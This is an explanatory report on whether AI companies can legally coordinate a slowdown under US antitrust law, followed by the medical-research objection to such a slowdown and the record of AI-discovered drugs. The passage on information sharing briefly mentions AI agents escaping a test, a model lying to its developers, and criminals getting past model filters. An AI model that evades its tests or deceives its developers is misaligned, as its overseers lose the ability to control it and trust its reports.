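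The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its 69,000 members to compete on price. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing the fee, and the engineer had to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing prices first. When the government sued in 1972, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public, which is a serious concern when engineers design bridges.

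In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against the society's ban on competitive bidding. The trial judge had not determined whether competition made engineering more dangerous, and the Court agreed that he didn't need to. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, and that Congress had already decided that competition is good. He called arguing otherwise a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Stevens noted that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if they are badly made, and that an exception for every dangerous product would practically repeal the Act.

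The engineers' defence closely resembles the case for pacing. In both, competition pushes firms to cut corners and outsiders bear the harm. AI companies could therefore still lose even if they escaped the per se rule, because a court would not count the main benefit of their agreement. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected another request for special treatment on social grounds, this time from the NCAA, which runs American college sports.

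Companies could make two arguments in their defense. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't customers. Lawyers could also present safety as a form of quality, which courts do consider. In 1993 a federal appeals court let the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue that an agreement among universities on student aid had improved the education they offered. But MIT was a non-profit giving money to poor students, and the engineers had also argued that competition would lower quality. A cautious company lawyer would not rely on either argument.

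Stevens still allowed an individual engineer to refuse to quote a price, just as an individual AI company can hold back a model. He also left Congress free to write exceptions into law, and some of the companies now want one.

### The carmakers and the smog

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them, according to the court opinion reproduced by vLex. Time reported that the federal government had encouraged the companies to work together against exhaust fumes. The government now accused them of "hindering and delaying" the devices as far back as 1953.

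Carmakers earned little from cleaner exhaust, because the driver paid for the device while the benefit went to everyone who breathed the air. A company that fitted a good device would also have shown regulators that it was possible, and regulators could then have required one on every car. So each company was better off if none moved first. In 1964, California approved exhaust devices made by outside firms, and carmakers that had said they needed until the 1967 models then fitted their own a year earlier.

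The parties agreed that October to a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a binding order. The carmakers paid no fines and admitted nothing. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. Because they settled, no court ruled on whether they had broken the law, which makes the case a weaker precedent than the engineers'. It still shows what antitrust officials fear when rivals say they are cooperating for the public good.

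Unlike the carmakers, who delayed a remedy, the AI companies would be delaying what they regard as the danger. But if they set safety standards together, they could delay remedies too. If one company found a much better but expensive way to control its agents, regulators could require the others to adopt it, so the others would have a reason to settle on something cheaper. Companies could reduce this risk by agreeing only on minimum standards and leaving each company free to exceed them.

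Official encouragement would not necessarily protect AI companies from a lawsuit, just as it did not protect the carmakers. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by showing that government officials had tacitly approved it. Under the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies are to meet regularly and develop common safety standards, but the president's signature does not exempt what they decide at those meetings from the Sherman Act.

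### Three agreements, from safest to riskiest

Suppose the leading AI companies agree to share information about threats. If one discovers how criminals are getting past its filters, or that its agents have escaped from a test, it tells the others within a day. A court would almost certainly judge the agreement under the rule of reason, and the companies would have a good case because none of them has promised to sell or develop less. Felstead notes that six large companies have shared information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2025.

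The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts some of this exchange from antitrust law, by letting companies share warnings about cyberattacks and ways of defending against them. Warnings about the summer's attacks by AI agents could plausibly qualify. A report that a model had helped someone design a virus, or had lied to its developers, fits the exemption much less well. The act was also due to expire in 2025, and Congress then extended it for only months at a time. With or without an exemption, the companies would have to leave out prices and release dates. That would be hard, because a warning about an unreleased model would reveal to rivals what the model can do.

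A common safety test is somewhat riskier. Rivals often set technical standards together, and courts usually judge them by the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, though only models that were already public. The legal risk grows if established companies design the test to keep others out. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the fire-safety code, and the Supreme Court held that they could be sued for doing so. A test that only a company with thousands of chips could run would invite the same complaint.

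The consequences of failing a test also matter. Companies that only publish their results still decide individually what to release, but if they all promise to hold back any model that fails, they have agreed to limit output under certain conditions. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a version in which each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one company's model fails. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct pact, especially if the auditor is independent and the test leaves no room for discretion. But a judge would notice that one company's failure still stops another company's work.

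A cap on training compute is the kind of agreement most exposed to an antitrust challenge. If the companies agree not to train any model with more than a fixed number of operations before 2028, they have set a common limit on how much their products can improve. They could argue that compute is an input and that they have not limited what they sell. The carmakers' case suggests that this argument would not persuade the government, which objected in that case to an agreement about research and development.

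Defenders of Larsen and Dean's cap have one argument that an antitrust court could consider, which is that freeing computing power for customers might make existing models cheaper or faster. A judge applying the rule of reason could weigh that benefit against the loss of better models, but a judge applying the per se rule would not consider it. A joint promise to observe Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period would face the same problem, whereas Anthropic's 14-day wait is legal as long as the company decided on it alone.

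### Legal routes short of an exemption

The quickest route is for a company to describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and request a business review letter. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it does, or that it won't say. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The department sped up its letters during the COVID-19 pandemic, an example that ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, discusses in connection with AI. In July 2020 it told Eli Lilly and five other companies that it would not challenge them for sharing information about manufacturing capacity for antibody treatments. That request was easier to grant than one to delay better AI, because the companies wanted to produce more medicine sooner. A letter states only the department's present intentions, and it does not bind states or private plaintiffs.

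The agencies could also give general guidance. In guidelines from 2000, they promised not to challenge certain research collaborations if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with them. They withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry in early 2026 about replacing them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, asked the agencies to cover coordination on safety testing. Restoring the old guidelines would do little to help companies slow down together, because antitrust officials tolerate cooperation when enough rivals stay outside it, and a slowdown fails unless nearly all rivals join.

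The National Cooperative Research and Production Act goes further than a letter because it binds every court. Judges must apply the rule of reason to joint research and testing, and partners who notify the government in advance risk paying only actual damages rather than triple damages. Joint safety tests would probably qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict what the partners market or provide. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes that Congress amend it to allow temporary, reviewable pauses that respond to specific dangers.

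Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may be the existing law best suited to a slowdown. It lets the president bring companies together to make voluntary agreements that help the national defence, and gives the companies a legal defence against antitrust suits over what they do to carry out those agreements. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It is unclear whether a slowdown would meet the law's national-defence requirement, particularly if officials believe that American security depends on keeping ahead of China. The president would also have to be willing to use the power for a slowdown.

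Finally, the government could order the companies to slow down. A company that obeys a valid law has not conspired with anyone, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but doubts that Congress will act soon. Amodei's November proposal takes this approach. Companies may lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint appeals to the government, even when the lobbyists hope to hurt a competitor.

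The table applies these routes to the three agreements. Where no court or agency has taken a position, the entries are inferences from the terms of each law.

| Route | Sharing threat information | Common safety test | Cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Good chance of a favourable answer | Good chance, if outsiders can use the test | Poor chance; private suits remain possible in any case |
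| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Covered if part of joint research | Covered, unless failing the test blocks a release | Excluded |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Possible | Possible | Possible, but hard to justify as the least harmful option |
| Government mandate | No antitrust problem | No antitrust problem | No antitrust problem |

None of these routes would remove the legal risk abroad. The European Union has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition, and an American letter or statute would not bind its officials.

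### The request for a waiver and Washington's answer

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that government mediation would help companies coordinate and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for a waiver. The next day, his colleague Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Such talks are not illegal in themselves, but their legal risk depends on whether the companies discussed safety methods or how fast to develop AI.

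The scope of the requested waiver is also unclear. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. A waiver for conversations might cover shared warnings and tests, but an exemption for a coordinated slowdown would also have to cover something like a cap on computing power.

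Earlier in 2026, before the public argument began, some senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Congress had enacted no exemption when the first lawsuit was filed on 18 September, and in mid-November antitrust specialists were still debating whether it should.

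The administration was hostile to the request. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was the first to react publicly, on 15 September, though he stressed that he was speaking for himself and that Trump would set AI policy. He said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would free existing companies from competing with each other. Sacks had made the same charge of regulatory capture. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", from the investors' term "moat" for anything that protects a company from competition.

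Ferguson accepts some cooperation between rivals, and in 2024 he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. The Justice Department was also wary before September. In April, its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI without companies breaking the rules on collaboration, as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports.

### Buist v. Anthropic

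Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in a federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want triple damages, a jury trial and an injunction to stop the alleged agreement.

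The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. As Stan explains, they also argue that asking for a waiver showed that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one showed intent. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they may not need to.

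The plaintiffs say a coordinated slowdown could harm people who pay for the companies' models, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Subscribers pay partly for future improvements, so they get less for their money if rivals have agreed to hold those improvements back. Individual losses would be small but could add up. In a hypothetical case where 20 million subscribers each lost a dollar's worth of improvement a month for a year, the loss would be $240 million and triple damages would be $720 million. Patients who might have benefited from a drug found with a better model would have a much harder time suing, because courts generally reject antitrust claims from people so far removed from the affected market.

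The plaintiffs' first difficulty is showing that there was an agreement. Hassabis endorsed a direction but did not promise to do anything, and Altman named no rate of progress. Each could have reached his view alone, and a 2007 Supreme Court ruling requires the plaintiffs to offer facts that suggest more than parallel behaviour. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may help them most, because it refers to contact between the companies. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, the plaintiffs could learn what the companies discussed.

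They would also have to show that models improved more slowly as a result. Anthropic postponed training its next model, but says it made its commitments without waiting for others. An economist would have to estimate how good the models would otherwise have been, and even the companies are often wrong about their next release. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026.

### Whom would an exemption serve?

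Critics of the exemption argue that it would weaken competition. Every leading company spends enormous sums because its rivals do. If they could all agree to train less, each would save money without falling behind, and today's ranking would tend to last. Customers would have no faster company to turn to. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". But the argument about competition applies even if Amodei is entirely sincere, because an agreement not to compete has the same effect on prices and quality whatever its motive.

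But a slowdown alone would not serve the leaders very well. Smaller American companies and Chinese ones could catch up while the leaders held back, a problem any cartel faces when outsiders can enter its market. The leaders would gain most if the government also made it hard for other companies to enter, which is why Ferguson objected to combining an exemption with new regulation. How much they would gain therefore depends largely on whether the rules apply only to companies at the frontier or also burden those trying to reach it.

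Supporters of an exemption start from the collective-action problem. In June, Anthropic's research institute wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if the other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Felstead argues that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such a deal. Even a company that expected to win would face years of litigation. He also suspects that fear of antitrust law is why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. The risk of a lawsuit is real, since public endorsements were enough to prompt one in *Buist*. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for weeks without an exemption, so the fear has not stopped them from talking.

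Many antitrust specialists think existing law is good enough. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins finds more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected views from experts across the political spectrum, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another objected that the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids officials from weighing safety against competition. The Chamber does not say how many experts replied, so this is a range of informed opinion rather than a survey.

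These positions often concern different agreements, so they conflict less than they seem to. Felstead agrees that most safety cooperation would probably survive in court. The experts who trust existing law have a strong case on shared warnings and common tests, where guidance or a prompt letter might be enough to reassure nervous lawyers. Their case is much weaker on a compute cap, because guidance can't change what a court would do in a private lawsuit.

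An exemption could also allow companies to cooperate on safety without allowing a cap. In 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a bill that would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent "frontier model risk". They would be safe from damages, but the Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a judge to stop anything anticompetitive. Such a law would make companies much less afraid to discuss safety and would do little to protect a cartel, as long as judges did not read "assistance" to include a promise to train less.

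For a real slowdown, a mandate from Congress has a clear advantage over an exemption, because elected officials would set the limit instead of the companies that benefit from it. But a mandate would not resolve Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry, because Anthropic can afford risk assessments, licensed testers and evaluators more easily than a start-up can. Congress could apply these requirements only above a high compute threshold, but a company trying to catch up would reach that threshold just as it became a serious competitor.

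## What is the argument that a slowdown would hold back medical research?

Critics of a slowdown argue that better AI would bring treatments sooner, so delaying it would lead to more deaths. Patients could lose far more than the subscribers who are suing over a slowdown. Unlike the complaints about cartels and regulatory capture, this objection does not depend on distrusting the companies, and someone can make it while accepting that Amodei is sincere and that AI is dangerous.

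### The argument step by step

The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Stronger AI makes medical discovery faster.
2. The models that a slowdown would hold back, general-purpose frontier models, are the ones that matter for medical discovery.
3. If frontier models improve more slowly, treatments will therefore reach patients later.
4. When treatments come later, people die or stay ill who would otherwise have recovered.
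5. Anyone who wants a slowdown must therefore show that it would do more good than this harm.

Researchers could test whether stronger AI speeds up discovery by comparing similar teams with and without it. They would need to count outcomes that matter to patients, such as drugs that succeed in Phase 2 trials, which give the first real evidence that a drug works. Hours saved or molecules proposed would not be enough. So far this premise is mostly a forecast. No drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market when Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* appeared, and Primack and Rychlewski (2026) warned in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that rhetoric is no substitute for results. Critics of a slowdown can fairly reply that they are talking about stronger models than today's.

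Even if AI speeds up medical discovery, the gains may not come from frontier models. AlphaFold, which predicted the shape of every protein in the human body, is a specialised model, a type that the proposed limits would mostly not affect. Altman has suggested that AI with ten gigawatts of computing power might work out how to cure cancer, in which case very large general models would be essential. A useful test would be to give biologists successive generations of a general-purpose model and see whether their results keep improving. If they do nearly as well with an older model as with the newest, a slowdown would do little to hold back medical research.

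Faster discovery brings treatments to patients sooner only if slow discovery is what delays them. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares Phase 2 trials to a slow toll booth, where switching from a Toyota to a Ferrari doesn't shorten a driver's wait. Testing how far he is right would require measuring how long drugs spend at each stage and which stages AI shortens.

The link between later treatments and deaths is the easiest part of the argument to support. More than 188,000 people die of cancer every week, and better treatments would save some of them. But a treatment has to reach the people who need it. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although cheap antibiotics cure most cases. An estimate of the harm from delay therefore has to account for who would get a new treatment and how soon.

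The conclusion is partly a moral claim about who has to prove what, so no experiment can settle it. It also depends on how much a slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

### Amodei's forecast, turned against him

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* repeats the upper end of that forecast, along with his warnings about misuse and loss of control. In the first paragraph of his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years".

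Critics of a slowdown can base their argument on Amodei's own view. He seems to think that cures for most major diseases may be only a few years away, but he still wants to slow AI progress. At the present death rate, about 800,000 people would die of cancer during a one-month delay to a complete cure.

This argument works well against Amodei because it relies only on his own beliefs, but it proves little to anyone who doesn't share them. If the forecast is far too optimistic, the estimate of lives lost is far too high. In posts that Transformer quotes, Amodei has conceded that most people find talk of AI curing cancer "deceptive" and that AI companies have not yet delivered on their big promises.

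Critics who accept the forecast face a different problem, because an AI system able to cure most major diseases within a decade would also be a powerful aid to anyone designing a biological weapon. This makes it hard to believe Amodei's hopes for AI while dismissing his fears. Mowshowitz lists the usual objections to a pause in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, and two of them conflict in the same way. Some people say AI's potential is too valuable to give up, and others say AI has too little potential for a pause to be necessary.

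Amodei's two forecasts also start from different dates. His 2024 forecast starts when powerful AI arrives, so delaying powerful AI by a year would delay the cures by about a year, unless laboratories used the time to collect data or prepare faster trials. His 2026 forecast of five to ten years starts from the present and appears in an essay that also proposed a slowdown. It may therefore already allow for slower progress, in which case critics who add the delay to it would be counting the delay twice.

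### How Amodei answers

Amodei's simplest answer is that progress would still seem fast. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, more specifically describes a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". That should reassure anyone who thinks pacing means stopping, but it does not fully answer the critics, who are comparing a slower future with a faster one. If medical research could go ten times as fast as today and a slowdown held it to three times, patients would be much better off than now but worse off than without the slowdown.

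In November Amodei went further and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how companies build it. If he is right, people could have nearly the same cures a little later and at much lower risk, but only if the extra time makes AI safer. The many years of slowdown that Lifland wants could harm patients far more than a short delay would.

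A slowdown could also bring cures sooner. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up this idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". For example, a serious AI disaster might frighten governments into shutting down useful research along with the dangerous kind, so a slowdown that prevented the disaster would save time. The strength of this argument depends on how likely such a disaster is, which is what the two sides disagree about.

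Amodei also responds to the argument by citing his own and his family's experience of illness. He wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In November he added that some of the diseases he had hoped to treat as a biologist had affected him and his family, and that he moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said it made him angry when people called him a doomer, given how his father had died.

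This history makes it hard to accuse him of not caring about patients, but it doesn't show how long a slowdown would delay a cure. His father's death is also a good example of what critics of a slowdown fear, since a cure a few years earlier might have saved his father.

### Who makes the argument

The investor Marc Andreessen made the most sweeping version of the argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, raised a milder version in an interview with Amodei. He asked whether the big risk was really that slightly wrong regulation would slow progress and deprive people of a great deal of welfare, though he was thinking of economic growth in general.

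AI executives use the same hope to win support for building faster. *Must AI cure cancer?* describes how they and other enthusiasts present a cancer-free world as justifying huge spending on data centres and "nearly any and all downsides". The essay calls the hope itself "hardly a pie in the sky notion".

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes a philosophical version of the argument, in reply to people who would slow AI down mainly for the sake of the very distant future. It opposes policies that impose "massive, concrete harms on people alive today" in exchange for speculative benefits that would take billions of years to appear in full. Many people share the intuition that people alive today come first, and nearly everyone has a relative who might not survive a long delay. But an AI catastrophe would kill people alive today too, so putting them first does not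 settle whether to slow down.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and signed the July statement, takes the opposite view in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks there is a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse. He thinks avoiding this matters more than gaining AI's benefits, partly because few things could do more than delay those benefits. That is true for humanity as a whole, but a patient who dies during the delay loses them permanently. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give such patients compared with humanity as a whole.

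The best-known opponents of the September proposals have relied more on other arguments than on medical research. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury official telling reporters, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* reports that Huang wants AI developed "as fast as we can", though he added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products. Zuckerberg has asked the government to test and approve new treatments faster, which it could do whether or not AI progress slows.

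Several drug developers and biotech investors are more cautious about what AI can do. Kaiser (2026), in *AI will only revolutionize drug discovery and development*, expects general-purpose models to change medical science only under certain conditions, and not in the way some AI leaders claim. Eric Kelsic, the chief executive of Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer by itself but will be a critical part of curing all disease. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* notes that Amodei himself thinks much depends on researchers learning to use AI and on organisations changing how they work. If so, laboratories could still make a lot of progress during a slowdown by learning to use the models they already have.

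### The older dispute about slow drug approval

Economists have argued for half a century that caution about new drugs leads to deaths that go unnoticed. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a new drug was effective, as well as safe, before selling it.

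The economist Sam Peltzman published a study of that law in 1973. The number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half. He used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and blamed it for most of the fall. He then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients and subtracted what patients saved by not buying useless ones. He concluded that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines would have. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962, that it also happened in other countries, and that many of the missing drugs would have added little.

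William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain, where many new drugs went on sale years earlier, a gap known as the "drug lag". He estimated that one British heart drug, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Such deaths attract little attention because a patient who dies for lack of a drug may never learn that it exists, while someone injured by a bad drug can testify before Congress. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one.

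Later evidence supports part of this argument. In 1992 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, to charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues calculated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. People had been dying because of delays, and the FDA could shorten those delays without lowering its standard of proof. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Similar drugs saved lives without that side effect, so Wardell and the cautious officials were each partly right.

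The people who would die because of an AI slowdown would be even harder to identify. Everyone would notice an AI catastrophe, but nobody could tell which patients died because a model came out in 2029 instead of 2028. Legislators who thought only about identifiable victims would probably slow AI too much.

But the comparison with drug approval is weak in other ways. Wardell could point to drugs that British doctors were already prescribing, whereas nobody knows which drugs a future AI model would help to find. Approval is also the last step before a drug goes on sale, so delaying it by a year makes patients wait about a year longer. A frontier model contributes much earlier, so delaying it may delay the drug by less, or not at all, if a later step is the bottleneck. The dangers also differ, because a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it and a regulator can withdraw it, while an AI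 catastrophe could kill people who had never used AI and might be irreversible.

FDA officials may delay too much because they get blamed for bad drugs but get little credit for good ones. AI companies, by contrast, largely decide for themselves when to release a model, and competition pushes them to hurry. If Congress gave an agency the power to block models, as Amodei proposes, that agency could also delay too much. Legislators could guard against this by setting deadlines for its decisions and giving it enough money to hire good testers.

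In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei predicts many treatments that work very well "out of the blue" and urges drug regulators not to meet them with "excessive skepticism". Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, objects that a more promising drug does not take less time to test. A trial that measures how many patients stay free of cancer for five years has to last at least five years. She would rather run more early trials, and run them faster. Amodei can consistently want faster drug approval and slower AI, because regulators can withdraw a bad drug but may not be able to undo an AI catastrophe. But he should count the unseen victims of AI regulation as carefully as those of drug regulation.

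### What follows for policy

Andreessen concludes that any slowdown is wrong, so he has to assume that no reduction in the risk of catastrophe could justify even a 14-day delay. The same reasoning would require abolishing Phase 3 trials, the large final tests that delay every drug that works. Calling the delay murder also ignores the difference between killing people and failing to save them. When someone dies of cancer, most people blame the disease, not the politicians who could have spent more on research.

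A more moderate critic asks supporters of a slowdown to count the medical harm it would cause and show that the benefits are larger. This request is hard to refuse, and Amodei largely accepts it, since AI's benefits are one of his reasons for opposing a pause. The test is much harder to meet for Lifland's slowdown of many years than for a 60-to-90-day wait. Supporters can in turn ask the companies to show that the benefits of speed justify the danger to everyone else. Some patients would accept a delay. Emma Pierson, a Berkeley AI professor who has a high inherited risk of breast cancer, has written that she would wait longer for a cure if that meant a more careful approach to AI, though she cannot decide this for other patients.

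Another possible conclusion is that a slowdown should exempt medicine. An exemption would be simple if specialised models and existing general ones can do most of the medical work, but then a slowdown would do medicine little harm anyway. If cures depend on stronger general models, companies could use the exemption to avoid the slowdown by labelling their training runs medical.

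## What has AI done for medical research so far?

AI has sped up the early laboratory stages of drug discovery, and a few drugs that companies found or designed with it have done well in trials. But as of mid-November 2026, the FDA had not approved any new drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest is a psoriasis pill, which the agency should decide on in March 2027. Nearly all the clinical results come from specialised models, and companies designed the leading drugs years before today's frontier models existed.

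### From target to approval

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease. Once researchers have chosen a target, they look for hits, which are molecules that bind to it. Chemists then alter the best hits until they have a molecule that is potent, reaches the right part of the body and does not seem toxic. Researchers test this molecule in cells and animals, then in people, before the company asks a regulator for permission to sell it.

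In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long each stage takes and how often projects get through it, and researchers still often cite their figures. The table combines those figures with the FDA's trial sizes, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Stage | Typical duration | Share that succeed | How companies use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Varies widely | No estimate | Search papers, genetic data and patient data for likely targets |
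| Finding hits | 1 year | 80% | Screen huge libraries of molecules |
| Turning hits into leads | 1.5 years | 75% | Predict how tightly each variant will bind |
| Improving the lead | 2 years | 85% | Propose new molecules; predict absorption and toxicity |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% | Predict which molecules will be toxic |
| Phase 1 (20 to 100 people) | 1.5 years | 54% | Help choose doses |
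| Phase 2 (up to several hundred patients) | 2.5 years | 34% | Choose the disease, or the patients most likely to benefit |
| Phase 3 (300 to 3,000 patients) | 2.5 years | 70% | Find eligible patients; analyse data |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 years | 91% | Draft documents |

On these figures, about one project in 24 produces an approved drug, and doing so takes 13 and a half years. About 12% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 win approval. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate of up to 15 years and $2.6 billion per drug. Estimates that high include the money companies spend on drugs that fail.

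Two-thirds of the drugs that enter Phase 2 fail there, often because blocking the target does less for patients than researchers had hoped. David Shaywitz, a physician who writes about the drug industry, says in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that when he and his colleagues modelled equal improvements at different points in drug development, better success rates in trials, especially around Phase 2, helped most. By Paul's figures, if half of all drugs passed Phase 2 instead of 34%, 17 of every 100 drugs entering trials would win approval instead of 12.

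Companies mostly use AI early in drug development. It can check billions of molecules for a good fit with a protein, but a guest on Science Friday called this "only the very first step". Shaywitz compares it to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. Chemists have plenty of data on which molecules bind to which proteins, but far less on which proteins matter in a sick person.

### Rentosertib for lung fibrosis

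Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and patients typically live three to five years after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not stop it. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used one AI system to pick a protein to target, TNIK, and another to design rentosertib, an oral drug that blocks it.

Insilico tested rentosertib in China in a Phase 2a trial, a small early version of Phase 2. Doctors randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly checked safety, and the drug passed, although some patients stopped taking it because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports an average gain of 98.4 millilitres on the highest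 dose and an average loss of 20.3 millilitres on the placebo.

The gain is encouraging because patients with the disease normally lose lung capacity. But each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the uncertainty range for the gain, about 11 to 186 millilitres, overlapped with the placebo group's range. The trial also lasted only twelve weeks, which is short for a disease that develops over years.

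The first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib received the drug in September 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the trial will enrol about 320 people at 47 Chinese centres and compare a year of rentosertib with a year of placebo, with the main results due around October 2029. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the drug will be "the first and only of its kind" if it outperforms standard treatment and changes the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Beating a placebo would not by itself show that rentosertib outperforms existing drugs.

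Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule ready for formal safety tests, a step that takes four and a half years by Paul's figures. The main Phase 3 results will come more than eight years after Insilico chose the molecule in early 2021.

### Zasocitinib for psoriasis

Zasocitinib has much stronger clinical evidence, but AI contributed less to it. The pill blocks TYK2, an immune protein that helps cause the inflamed skin of psoriasis. Chemists struggled to block TYK2 without also blocking its close relatives, the JAK proteins, which can cause serious side effects. Nimbus Therapeutics used machine learning and physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and identified zasocitinib in 2020. The Japanese company Takeda later bought the drug for $4 billion up front.

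Takeda ran two Phase 3 trials comparing zasocitinib, a pill for plaque psoriasis, with a placebo and an older pill, apremilast. One enrolled 1,108 people, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*. After 16 weeks, 69 to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13% on the placebo.

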